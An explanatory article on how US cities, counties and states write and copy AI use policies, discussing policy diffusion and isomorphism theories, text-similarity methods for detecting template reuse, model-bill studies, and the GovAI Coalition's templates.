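# How copied templates spread AI governance language among local institutions

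## Local AI policies and why institutions come to resemble one another

An AI use policy is a public body's rules for how its staff and contractors may buy and use artificial intelligence. American cities, counties, health departments and police departments have written such rules since 2023. The rules bind the government that issues them, unlike laws that regulate companies. *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* (Liu, 2026) reviewed 24 public documents from major cities and found that most govern AI inside city operations. The exception was New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates employers and employment agencies.

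Many of these policies resemble one another, and some share whole sentences. Templates account for part of the resemblance. A template is a policy text offered to many bodies to fill in and adopt, often with blanks such as "[Agency]". The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José launched, publishes one set. Two towns under the same state law may also write the same clause without either having read the other's. A government that does copy may have seen the text work elsewhere, or may just want to look like the city it copied from. Political scientists and sociologists developed theories of both long before local governments wrote AI policies.

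### What the policies cover

*Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026) is a good guide to what local AI policies usually contain. It lists 14 recommendations and was published on Coates' Canons, a University of North Carolina blog about local government law.

Confidential data is the most obvious concern. An employee who pastes a personnel file into a public chatbot gives it to an outside company, so policies forbid staff to enter protected information into these tools. San Francisco's guidelines set different data limits for different city-licensed tools. Policies also require staff to check outputs, because language models sometimes invent facts and citations. A person must review the text before it goes into a decision or a letter, and that person is responsible for it. Boston's guidelines, which Route Fifty's *Cities across the US are embracing AI guidelines for local government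 workers* describes, include the statement "We are responsible for the outcomes of our tools."

AI policies need a public records clause because using a chatbot creates documents. In North Carolina, an employee's prompts and the tool's responses are public records if the employee was doing public business, unless an exception applies. Coates' Canons recommends work accounts because a county would find it hard to locate and produce logs kept in an employee's personal account. Many policies also require staff to disclose or label work they made with AI, but it can be hard to decide whether that rule covers an internal email or a memo that began as an AI draft and then went through a dozen human revisions.

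The last common element is approval of tools. Under the procedures of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for example, a planner who wants to use a chatbot to summarise residents' comments must acquire it through the same process as any other software, even if it is free, and must get approval from the Technology Solutions Department before opening an account.

Beyond this core the policies vary, sometimes even when they use the same words. Liu found that the vast majority of the 24 documents list guiding principles such as transparency and fairness. In Spokane, transparency means that documentation exists and that people can understand an AI system and its data sources. In San José it also means telling the public what the city uses and why, and the city keeps a public inventory to do this. Only 7 of the 24 documents name prohibited uses. Nashville bars fully automated decisions made without meaningful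 human oversight if they could substantially affect residents, while Long Beach's prohibitions name particular products.

### From Boston's guidelines to 2026

Boston published its guidelines in May 2023. Its chief innovation officer, Santiago Garces, had watched ChatGPT spread and expected employees to use such tools whatever the city did, so the guidelines encouraged experiments within limits. Tempe, Arizona, released a policy a month later.

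In October, Jordan, Pine and Geraghty (2023) compared the AI rules of Boston, San José, Seattle and Tempe in *The Ethics and Governance of Generative AI*, written for the National League of Cities (NLC), an association of municipal governments. The four cities had taken quite different approaches. Boston relied on employees' judgment and disclosure. San José had staff record each use on a form and sent every algorithmic system to its Digital Privacy Office for assessment. Seattle required all software, including free and pilot products, to go through procurement. Tempe set up a steering committee and called for evaluations twice a year. In December 2023, the much smaller city of Lebanon, New Hampshire, followed with a policy that drew heavily on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a federal statement of principles.

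States were writing rules for their own agencies in the same period, and at least 30 had issued guidance by the time the National Academies published *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025). Professional associations then became more active on the subject. The U.S. Conference of Mayors published its *Mayors AI Playbook* in January 2026, after a year of workshops run with Google. A month later, Novak (2026), the executive director of the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), reported in *Continuing the AI Conversation* that AI was the top issue in the association's latest member survey. In October the NLC issued guidance on writing a city policy.

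### How many governments have a policy

Jordan (2026), in *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*, wrote in May 2026 that nine percent of local governments have a formal AI policy and ten percent have assigned AI personnel. The article names no survey in its text, but both numbers match ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, a survey from April and May 2024. In that survey, 9.0 percent of respondents had an organisation-wide policy or strategy and 10.3 percent had hired or appointed staff to guide AI use. It seems very likely that this survey is the source, in which case the figures published in 2026 describe the spring of 2024.

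Jordan's other numbers have similar histories. The figure of 38 percent for local technology leaders who call their organisations unprepared matches a 2024 Public Technology Institute survey reported in American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* In that survey, 11 percent of IT executives said one person was responsible for coordinating AI, which is close to ICMA's figure for staff. Jordan also writes that 96 percent of mayors are interested in AI. That figure probably comes from the survey behind Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mayors are interested in generative AI, but adoption rates remain low*, where it refers to city staff around the world. Of the 80 mayors surveyed, 78 percent were interested.

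The ICMA survey is still the best national baseline. It drew 635 responses, mostly from chief administrators, and 41 percent came from communities of 5,000 to 24,999 people. The early rules were informal. Only 0.6 percent of respondents (about four governments) had a resolution on AI from their governing body, so nearly all the policies must have come from managers rather than elected councils. Sixty-nine percent had taken none of the listed steps, and 48 percent called AI a low priority. Since AI now tops ICMA's list of member concerns, the share with a policy has almost certainly risen.

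No one has measured well how common local AI policies are. The highest recent figure is in Tyler Technologies' *AI at the Local Level*, where 33 percent of municipal respondents had a policy or governance framework and another 30 percent were developing one. But Tyler sells software to governments, the article is sponsored content, and the respondents were 54 officials. Surveys of smaller places found fewer policies. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff of Pennsylvania townships and boroughs. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, and most had no policy on it. WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026) describes a survey of Wisconsin cities and villages, answered by 92 of 579 governments, in which few had policies or other structures to govern AI. Policies are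 probably common in large cities and still missing in many small ones.

### How one government's policy becomes another's

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice of policy affects the choices of others, so it excludes policies that are similar by coincidence. Boston and Tempe published their AI policies a month apart, but Tempe's chief data officer, Stephanie Deitrick, had begun considering a framework about a year and a half before its release, so Boston's example can hardly have prompted Tempe to start.

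In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence for four distinct mechanisms of diffusion.

One is learning: a government looks at what a policy did elsewhere and adopts it because the results were good. Shipan and Volden could not watch officials learn, so they measured the opportunity, using the share of a state's population that already lived under local smoking rules. Small Pennsylvania governments would like to learn about AI in just this way. Silva and colleagues asked what support would help most, and respondents wanted to see how peer governments in their region were using AI. Written guidance ranked well below that. (Wanting to learn is not the same as having learned, of course. A borough has learned in this sense only if it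 picks a rule because the rule worked next door.)

Competition shapes local policy when people or businesses can take their money to another city. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants, for example, if diners can drive to the next town. This mechanism fits AI use policies poorly, since a rule about what clerks may type into a chatbot does not send shoppers or jobs elsewhere. It could matter in limited cases, as when two neighbouring cities both want a technology company's pilot project and might each soften their review of new tools to win it.

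Imitation means copying another government in order to look like it, whatever the policy's effects. The smoking study tested for imitation by checking whether a city followed its nearest larger neighbour. Cities often did, but the effect faded quickly, and large cities were less prone to it. A small town that adopted Boston's list of principles because it was Boston's would be imitating. Coates' Canons reports that a number of state and local AI policies contain "substantially similar terms", some of them impractical or illogical. This suggests imitation, because a government that had weighed each rule on its merits would probably have removed the illogical ones, but the governments could equally have copied the terms because they were in a hurry.

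Coercion, the fourth mechanism, is pressure from a government with power over another. In the smoking study, it came from state laws that pre-empted local ones. North Carolina's public-records law is a mild example of coercion in AI policy. A county there may choose to write nothing about AI, but if it writes a records clause, state law already determines most of the content. Fifty counties could therefore write nearly the same sentence without any copying.

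### Why organisations in one field grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations are so similar. They used the term institutional isomorphism for the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike, which can happen whether or not the change makes them work better. A field is the group of organisations that deal with one another in some area of life, including peers, suppliers, regulators and professional bodies. DiMaggio and Powell identified three pressures behind this tendency.

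Coercive pressure comes from the organisations an institution depends on and from the expectations of the surrounding society. North Carolina's records law is an example, and a funder's grant condition would be too, even if no legislature had voted on it.

Mimetic pressure arises when an organisation is unsure what to do and models itself on another that seems legitimate or successful. Lebanon's policy is a plausible example. In December 2023 nobody had much experience of governing chatbots in a city hall, and the White House Blueprint was a prestigious text on a related subject. The Blueprint was not binding, so coercion cannot explain the borrowing.

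Normative pressure comes from the professions. City managers and technology officers train in similar programmes, go to the same conferences, and carry a shared idea of proper practice from one employer to the next. For AI, the associations do much to spread that idea. The National League of Cities' *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City* (2026) requires a member login, so its advice reaches the cities that already belong. The pressure need not be purely professional. Google, which sells AI to governments, was a partner in the workshops behind the mayors' playbook.

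The two schemes overlap most on coercion, though DiMaggio and Powell's category is broader because it includes private organisations and informal expectations. Imitation and mimetic pressure are also similar, but Shipan and Volden define imitation as copying an admired government, while DiMaggio and Powell stress the uncertainty that makes a model attractive. Learning has no real counterpart among the three pressures, since isomorphism does not depend on evidence that the copied practice works. Competition for residents or trade, which DiMaggio and Powell left to other theories, has no real counterpart either.

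For AI use policies, the most important gap is in diffusion research. Shipan and Volden's four mechanisms describe how policies spread from one government to another, but they leave out the professional associations, universities and companies that give the same text to hundreds of governments at once. Normative pressure explains much of that spread. Diffusion research is still needed because it tries to predict which town will act next, which a theory of why organisations look alike does not do. A single case can also fit several labels. For example, a manager who downloads a respected city's policy after a conference session, under a state deadline, is responding to nearly all of these pressures. DiMaggio and Powell warned that their three types are not always distinct in practice.

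### Formal rules and daily work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that rules adopted partly to look right may have little to do with an organisation's work. People expect a properly run organisation to have certain structures, such as a personnel office or a planning department. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, and with it money and public trust, even if they do nothing for its output. But the structures often get in the way of daily work, or conflict with each other because they come from different parts of society. The organisation would lose legitimacy if it dropped them and efficiency if it followed them fully. So it keeps them on paper, lets staff work as before, and avoids inspecting too closely, while everyone assumes good faith.

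The resulting gap between an organisation's formal rules and its daily practice is called decoupling. Meyer and Rowan saw it as a fairly sensible way for an organisation to survive when it cannot meet all the demands placed on it, rather than as fraud.

When a council member or a reporter asks whether a city has an AI policy, the city can produce one without anyone asking for the minutes of the review committee. It is hard to say how often this happens. Officials who wrote early policies give practical reasons for them. Deitrick thought that something could go badly wrong if Tempe did not set out what it expected of staff. Lebanon's chief innovation officer, Melanie McDonough, found it harder to operate without a policy than with one, but she also told Route Fifty that "we go and answer to a city council and we answer to the public," which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by legitimacy.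 An official can sincerely hold both motives. What officials did after adopting a policy might therefore be better evidence than the reasons they gave for it.

### What hollow compliance would look like

Hollow compliance, the form of decoupling that matters most here, means adopting a policy without the staff, reviews or changes in behaviour that it calls for. An outsider can check for it by listing every duty the policy creates, with its deadline, and looking for the records each duty should produce. If the deadlines have passed and the records are missing, the compliance is hollow. Tempe's policy calls for evaluations twice a year, so there should be two sets of records for each year. San José's reporting form should have entries, and its register of algorithms should include the systems the city has bought. Chapel Hill's technology department should hold requests for new AI accounts.

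Only an adopter, meaning a body that has formally put a policy into force, can fail in this way. Joining a network or downloading a template does not make a body an adopter. The test also requires a policy that sets duties. An inspector can check almost nothing in a policy that consists only of principles, and little more in one that sorts uses into low, medium and high risk without saying what staff may do in each class.

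Capacity is the people, money, procedures and knowledge that let a body carry out its policy. Evidence of it includes a named person with hours set aside for the job, a budget line, a written review procedure and a record of training. ICMA's 2024 survey covered several of these, and most were less common than policies. While 9.0 percent had a policy or strategy, 6.0 percent had appointed a committee or task force, 5.5 percent had a budget line and 4.5 percent had run organisation-wide training. Staff were the exception, at 10.3 percent. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) describes a survey by the state technology officers' association, which found that states are creating AI leadership posts quickly but that many of the posts lack staff, funding or authority. Counting appointments can therefore overstate capacity unless the count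 also considers what appointees can decide and spend.

Low capacity makes hollow compliance more likely, but the two are not the same, and a large city may have ample staff and still ignore its own rules. How much capacity an institution needs depends on what it has promised. In a borough where a few employees handle everything from purchasing to payroll, the manager can enforce a ban on pasting confidential files into chatbots without new funding, but could not evaluate every AI system twice a year.

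Shared wording shows that two policies have a common source, but not whether anyone follows them. A town that copies San José's inventory clause and then fills in the inventory has done more than a city that carefully drafted its own policy but never convened the committee. Coates' Canons warns against copy-and-paste but still calls templates "a useful starting point". This seems right, since a small government that borrows its text can use the time it saves for training.

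One specific reason for suspicion, though, is that a policy written for one government assigns work to that government's offices. San José can send its algorithmic systems to a Digital Privacy Office because it has one. A town of 8,000 that adopts the same sentence must either find someone to do the job or leave it undone, and the text will be the same either way.

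## How copied policy text is detected and measured

To show that one government took its policy from another, a researcher compares the two texts, scores how much wording they share, and rules out other reasons for the match. A computer can compare and score the texts in minutes, but ruling out other reasons takes longer and often needs evidence from outside the texts. A similarity score measures only text reuse, which means the same or nearly the same wording in two documents, whatever the cause.

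### From a collection of policies to a list of matches

Detecting copied policy text starts with collecting the texts. State bills are fairly easy to collect because legislatures publish them. City policies are spread across intranets, council agenda packets and technology departments' web pages, and some cities never publish theirs, so any collection will overrepresent governments that put their policies online. The collection should also include the suspected source. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes the existing approach in research on American legislatures as identifying model bills written by organisations and then running matching algorithms over a large body of legislation.

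Software then splits each document into sentences. This is difficult with policies because much of the text is in bulleted lists, the full stops in "15 U.S.C." do not end a sentence, and page headers in PDF files get mixed into the text. Researchers often discard very short sentences, because a sentence like "This policy applies to all employees" could appear in any policy.

Next, the researcher standardizes names, replacing "[Agency]", "the City" and "City of Sacramento" with one placeholder, and does the same for job titles, dates and section numbers. Otherwise, a town's policy that fills in every blank would look less like its template than it is. At this stage, the researcher can also mark passages that come from a statute, so that they can be counted separately.

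Comparing every document with every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* documents, so 36 documents require 630 comparisons and 1,804 require about 1.6 million. Each comparison covers thousands of sentence pairs. Starting from known templates takes far less computation, because checking 1,804 documents against three templates requires 5,412 comparisons.

Researchers then have to decide how high a score counts as a match and how many matching sentences make two documents near-identical. These thresholds have no correct values. Low ones count coincidences as copying, and high ones miss copies that somebody edited. The best a researcher can do is read a sample of pairs on either side of each threshold and report how the count changes when the threshold is moved.

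Finally, the researcher dates the versions to establish which came first. Most similarity scores do not show this because they are symmetrical (if one policy matches another at 0.9, the reverse is also true). However, the date on a web page may be that of the latest revision rather than the original.

### Three ways to score a pair of sentences

A pair of sentences shows how the measures work. In Digital Government Hub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, an online copy of the GovAI Coalition's template, the workforce principle begins "Staff are empowered to use AI in their roles through education, training". The matching sentence in the City of Sacramento's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) has "End users" instead of "Staff" and is otherwise the same.

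Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two texts share, divided by the number of different items that appear in either one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same set of items). If the items are words, the template's fragment has 12 and Sacramento's has 13. They share 11, so together they contain 12 + 13 − 11 = 14 different words, and the score is 11/14, or 0.79.

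Comparing sets of words ignores order, so "AI may assist staff" and "staff may assist AI" get a perfect score. To account for order, researchers compare runs of consecutive words. The template's fragment contains 10 three-word runs and Sacramento's contains 11. They share 9 of the 12 distinct runs, which gives a score of 0.75. The rest of the sentence is identical in the two policies, and including it raises the scores to 0.85 for words and 0.84 for three-word runs.

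Jaccard similarity is poor at catching rewording. The template's principle on equity starts "AI systems support equitable outcomes for everyone", while Sacramento's starts "AI systems are designed to ensure fair outcomes for everyone." These share 5 of 12 distinct words (0.42) and only 1 of 12 distinct three-word runs (0.08). Anyone comparing the two would guess that the second sentence is an edited version of the first, but the score for three-word runs is close to zero. The measure also works badly on whole documents of different lengths, since ten copied sentences in a forty-page policy barely raise the score.

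Fuzzy matching instead counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. A common version adds up the characters deleted and inserted, divides by the combined length of the two texts, and subtracts the result from 1. Turning "Staff" into "End users" takes 5 deletions and 9 insertions. The two fragments total 148 characters, so the score is 1 − 14/148, or 0.91. This method handles typing errors, plurals and changes of tense well.

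Partial matching, a variant of fuzzy matching, compares the shorter text with the best-fitting stretch of the longer one. It can find a copied sentence inside a longer one, but it ignores whatever the drafter added. "Staff may not enter personal data into a chatbot" would match perfectly with the same sentence followed by "unless a supervisor approves". All versions of fuzzy matching do badly with thorough paraphrase and reordered clauses, and deleting "not" barely changes their scores.

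Cosine similarity, as researchers usually apply it to policies, compares meanings. A language model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, such that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Treating the lists as arrows *a* and *b*, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity compares two sentences by representing each as a vector, or arrow. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the sentences have little to do with each other. This measure would probably detect Sacramento's reworded sentence on equity.

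Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, used embeddings to analyze the AI policies of 130 American universities. Eight of these had a business school with its own policy, and in six cases the school's policy differed from the university's. Embeddings suit this comparison of content, but they are less suited to detecting copying because they are designed to look past wording. Two cities' policies written independently will score as highly similar if both tell staff to check a chatbot's output. Embeddings can also place a sentence close to its negation. It is therefore sensible to use them to find possible copies, which a researcher then checks with a measure of wording.

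How researchers clean the text can matter as much as which measure they choose. If a researcher treats "Staff" and "End users" as local names for the same people and replaces both with a placeholder, all of these scores rise to 1 and hide a difference in meaning. Sacramento defines end users to include contractors, consultants and volunteers, whom the template's scope lists separately from staff. Read literally, changing "Staff" to "End users" extends a promise of training to people who do not work for the city.

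### Model bills in state legislatures

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) tried fuzzy matching on a large scale in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. They studied 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions (1,564 state and 240 federal) introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Most of the bills would regulate people outside government, unlike AI use policies, but the problem of detecting copies is the same.

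The researchers compared the bills with three model bills. Workday, which sells human-resources software, reportedly developed the first. The second is the Online Civil Rights Act, released in December 2023 by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. The third is the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, finalised in August 2024 by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which supplies state legislators with model bills.

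Pham and colleagues ignored sentences of fewer than ten words and scored the rest by partial matching. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least 10 of the model's sentences reached 80 percent. The number of bills that passed was small:

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

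That makes 25 matches, or about 1.4 percent of the bills. Actual borrowing from these models is probably higher. The researchers cut 245 long bills down to the passages around their keywords, keeping 23 percent of the words on average, so they would have missed borrowed clauses elsewhere in those bills. The ten-sentence test could also miss a bill that took only the model's definitions.

The method does find a copy when there is an obvious one. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence for sentence. On a grid with one text along each side and every matching pair of sentences shaded, the matches form a diagonal line, with a break where the bill left out the model's section on data security. (Both the ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee had endorsed the bill, so its origin was no mystery.)

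The Workday results can be compared with earlier reporting. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that a confidential draft of the company's model closely resembled central parts of bills in California, Illinois, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and Washington. Pham and colleagues confirmed all of these except Connecticut's, which fell short of their threshold, and added a bill from Oklahoma.

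Yet Connecticut has some of the best evidence of a connection. The bill's sponsor, Senator James Maroney, told The Record that he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill, and key language in the two bills matched almost word for word. Maroney was still revising his bill at the time, and Pham and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each bill, so later edits may have removed the matches. The bill may also never have borrowed as many as ten sentences.

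The ten-sentence test is questionable for this model because critics objected most to a single line, which limits the rules to tools built or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. An employer could therefore escape the law by claiming that its hiring software is only advisory. A bill that copied only this line would contain the part of the model that its critics considered most harmful, but it would not appear in the table.

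The CWA (2026), a communications workers' union that opposes the Workday bills, lists them in at least 11 states, citing a 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, while the ACLU study found matches in six. Presumably the higher count includes bills that follow Workday's approach in different words.

The dates also make it hard to tell which text influenced which. Three bills from 2023 resemble Workday's model, which became public only in March 2024. Pham and colleagues could not tell whether Workday had shared its draft privately by then or whether the bills had influenced the draft. The same doubt applies to the Lawyers' Committee model, which came out in December 2023. Four similar bills date from that year, and some may well be older than the model.

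Matching text also doesn't show how the language reached a state. Rhode Island and Illinois both had matching bills, but a Workday spokesperson told The Record that the company had not lobbied on AI governance in either state. If that is true, the text may have reached them through other legislators. Maroney convened a working group of lawmakers from many states, and the sponsor of Washington's bill had talked to a colleague in California.

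### School guidance, and a missing study of cities

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large similarity study of public bodies' own AI guidance. It covers 36 documents from the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico, and looks for text reuse by counting shared runs of ten words and comparing sentence embeddings.

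The documents shared 6,239 ten-word runs. This count overstates the amount of copying because the runs overlap, so a copied sentence of 30 words produces 21 of them. The embeddings give a better idea of the scale. The documents shared 88 sentences at a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, the study's threshold for verbatim copying.

Much of the identified copying comes from a toolkit by the nonprofit initiative TeachAI. Wyoming's guidance uses the toolkit's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, but counting citations would not distinguish Wyoming, which reproduced the text, from a state that only listed TeachAI as a resource.

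Memon and colleagues also read every passage in which one state cites another. Of 61 such citations, 53 only point the reader to the other state's work. In the other 8, the citing state says it took something specific, as when Wisconsin describes material as "borrowed from" Washington. The researchers first classified two of the eight, including Wisconsin's, as ordinary references and noticed the admission on a second reading, which suggests that a careful reader can miss copying even when the state admits it.

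There seems to be no comparable study of municipal AI policies, although a brief search could easily have missed one. Liu's review of 24 city documents compared their themes rather than their sentences. Without a comparable study, there is no good estimate of how many American cities use template text. The evidence for cities, such as Sacramento, and for police departments comes from comparing individual policies with a template.

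### Similar texts that nobody copied

Even a careful similarity score doesn't show why two texts are alike, because governments with the same problem may arrive at the same answer independently. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) describes a study in which four researchers examined the goals and methods in 200 official AI policy documents from the United States and China, issued between 2016 and July 2024. They also used software to find recurring terms and identify which actors the texts mention together.

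National policies in the United States and China differed considerably, but local ones were surprisingly alike. California and Guangdong, both rich in technology companies, worked with universities and industry to stay ahead. Montana and Qinghai, which have far fewer resources, wrote modest, general plans. The researchers concluded that wealth and technical capacity mattered more than the political system. Officials in Montana and Qinghai are very unlikely to have copied each other. They had similar resources and faced similar questions, such as how to retrain displaced workers, and that was enough to produce similar policies. However, the study compared themes and terms, so it cannot explain why two policies would share a whole sentence.

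Two policies can have similar wording because both drew on the same source. The GovAI template credits its definition of AI to a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), and Sacramento's policy has nearly the same definition. This match alone is weak evidence that Sacramento used the template, because the city could have taken the definition from the statute. It may have done so, since Sacramento sets out the last part of the definition as a list, as the statute does, while the template puts it in one sentence. Memon and colleagues found a similar pattern in school guidance. All but one of the documents they studied address data privacy, and 29 cite the same federal law on student records. States in the same region had no more of their sources in common than states in different regions, which suggests that federal law and national organisations account for more of the overlap than neighbours do.

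The third explanation is a limited vocabulary, since there are only so many ways to describe an AI system on a form. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) examines 8,368 records covering 72 countries, from the public registers in which governments disclose the AI they use. Das and Guha reduced the registers' forms to 23 possible fields, such as the system's purpose, its legal basis and a way to appeal, and noted which fields each register had. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity of every pair of registers.

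The scores averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. Every register had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, and most asked for a description. Only the American register had a field for appeals. Some overlap would occur even if every government worked alone, because any register of this kind has to name the systems and the organisations responsible for them. The average therefore can't be attributed entirely to copying.

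Das and Guha tested for diffusion by checking whether registers adopted at about the same time were more alike. Pairs adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, against 0.504 for pairs adopted further apart. To check whether chance could explain this gap of 0.036, they used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the adoption years among the registers at random and recalculates the gap. A gap at least as large would be expected in about 18 percent of shuffles (*p* = 0.184), so they found no significant convergence. The registers did not fall into clear geographic groups either.

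This is weak evidence against copying. The 120 pairs come from only about sixteen registers, too few to detect a modest effect. A test of averages could also miss a single government that copied another's form outright, as may have happened with Chile and Colombia, the most similar pair. The comparison covered only which fields each register has, so it would not detect identical wording in the descriptions of those fields.

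Some features of a match help separate these explanations. Similar problems should lead to the same topics in different words. A shared source should produce identical wording, but only in the passages taken from it. A limited vocabulary should produce short matches of phrases found in most policies. Long matches of unusual wording, in the same order and across unrelated subjects, are hard to explain without copying. For example, "human oversight" appears in all sorts of AI policies, but the template and Sacramento's policy both open by establishing "a comprehensive, yet flexible, governance", which is much less likely to be a coincidence.

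### Mistakes, acknowledgements and drafting records

Evidence supports copying to the extent that it would be more likely with copying than without it. Two policies are fairly likely to share a sensible sentence about protecting personal data whether or not anyone copied. A shared mistake is stronger evidence, because two drafters working independently have no reason to make the same one. Editors of ancient texts have long used shared errors to work out which manuscripts descend from which.

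The GovAI template contains a mistake of this kind. In its opening section, the agency defines AI "to be a machine-based system", which is grammatical. The list of definitions at the end repeats the phrase without the verb, so the entry reads "'Artificial intelligence' or 'AI' to be a machine-based system". A town whose policy has the same broken sentence almost certainly got it from the template, or from another government that had used the template, because the statute does not contain the error.

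Sacramento corrected that entry, but other traces remain. The City of Sacramento's policy says the city "will follow an established incident response procedures" after a cybersecurity incident, where the template has "an Incident Response Plan". It looks as though someone made the noun plural and forgot to remove the "an". In the policy's first sentence, Sacramento changed the template's "a comprehensive, yet flexible, governance structure" by replacing "structure" with "and management", but left the "a". Either slip could be a typing error, but together, in sentences that otherwise follow the template, they are good evidence that somebody edited the template or a text derived from it. Fuzzy matching would treat them as small differences and lower the score slightly.

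A lack of shared mistakes does not rule out copying, because a careful editor would remove them. Researchers also cannot tell from a shared mistake whether a city used the template directly or copied a neighbour that had.

An acknowledgement can show where a policy's text came from. Digital Government Hub's copy of the template ends with a ready-made one crediting the work of thousands of people in the GovAI Coalition, and a city that leaves it in has named its source. Sacramento's policy does not mention the coalition, but this is weak evidence of independence, since governments have no general duty to credit the sources of their policies. A city may also thank an organisation out of courtesy after using very little of its text, so it is best to check the acknowledgement against the policy's wording.

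Drafting records are the best evidence. These include emails with a template attached, early drafts with tracked changes, staff reports to the council, and minutes of the meetings where officials discussed the text. Das and Guha write that identifying how a policy spread requires evidence of relationships among the adopters, such as direct borrowing of a template or technical assistance. A similarity score doesn't provide that evidence. In the Workday case, the evidence came from Maroney's own account and from a California legislator's press release, in which a Workday executive said the company was pleased to have contributed to the bill.

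A public-records request might show how a city drafted its AI policy, including which file the drafter opened first, what the city attorney struck out, and whether anybody asked how the rule had worked elsewhere. The last detail would help distinguish learning from imitation, two mechanisms of policy diffusion that can produce identical text. Some governments will have deleted their early drafts. Because these records are slow to collect, it makes sense to use similarity scores to choose which governments to ask.

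## The GovAI Coalition's templates for cities and counties

The template that Sacramento edited grew out of a purchasing problem. In 2023, San José's digital privacy team asked companies how their products used data and protected privacy, but the companies hesitated to answer. The team found that staff in other governments had the same problem and proposed that they work together. The resulting group, the GovAI Coalition, dates its first meeting to the first week of November 2023, with about 50 agencies taking part.

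Albert Gehami, San José's privacy officer, gave a slightly different account in *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI* (2024), published by SPUR, a Bay Area urban policy group. After San José published its 2023 guidelines for staff, officials around the country asked to use them. Talks with a few governments, including San Antonio, Austin and Portland's transit agency, showed that they were looking at the same AI systems and had many of the same questions. The two accounts are compatible, because governments had reason to bargain together with unhelpful vendors and also, given the demand for San José's text, to write together.

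### From a video call to a nonprofit

The GovAI Coalition released its first public templates on March 13, 2024. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (GovAI Coalition, 2024) describes seven resources, which volunteers from member agencies produced in four months. The main ones are an AI use policy, a manual for carrying it out, an incident response plan, and two documents for dealing with vendors, the AI FactSheet and the Vendor Agreement. The FactSheet is a form on which a company discloses the technical details of its product. The Vendor Agreement is a contract addendum with ten provisions on matters such as bias, human oversight and auditing.

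The coalition had just over 150 member agencies at that point. Slides from the GovAI Coalition (2025) list more than 850 in August 2025, with over 2,500 individual members. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports more than 900 agencies and 3,000 members for April 2026, so growth in the number of agencies seems to have slowed.

On April 7, 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reports that Khaled Tawfik, the city's chief information officer and the coalition's chair, explained the change to the council by saying that a city initiative has trouble growing and raising money. According to a city memo described by San José Spotlight, some philanthropic organisations wanted to help but were reluctant while a government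 ran the coalition. Government officials will still make up the nonprofit's board, but no city will have a reserved seat.

The coalition also plans to earn money from paid events, training and private sponsorships, as Macasero reported in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. Sponsorship could become awkward if the money comes from vendors, because the coalition began as an effort to get answers from them.

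Tawfik expected federal nonprofit status to take about nine months, which would mean early 2027. Meanwhile, the coalition has become a project of the Hopewell Fund, a charity that can receive grants on its behalf. The coalition is also looking for its first executive director, according to Industry Insider — California's *GovAI Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot*. The Packard Foundation's *Hopewell Fund* page lists two grants for the coalition in 2026, $118,000 for the separation from San José and $450,000 over three years for general support. The coalition's next annual summit is December 9 to 11, 2026.

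### What the policy template contains

The 2025 edition of the policy template, which Digital Government Hub hosts, is seven pages long. An adopter has to fill in its own name, the titles of its officers and the names of its related policies. Most titles come with the words "or equivalent".

The eight guiding principles are human-centred design, security and safety, privacy, transparency, equity, accountability, effectiveness, and workforce empowerment. The principles are worded as statements of fact, so a city that adopts the one on effectiveness declares that its AI systems "are reliable, meet their objectives", even if nobody has checked that this is true. A later clause commits the agency to uphold the principles.

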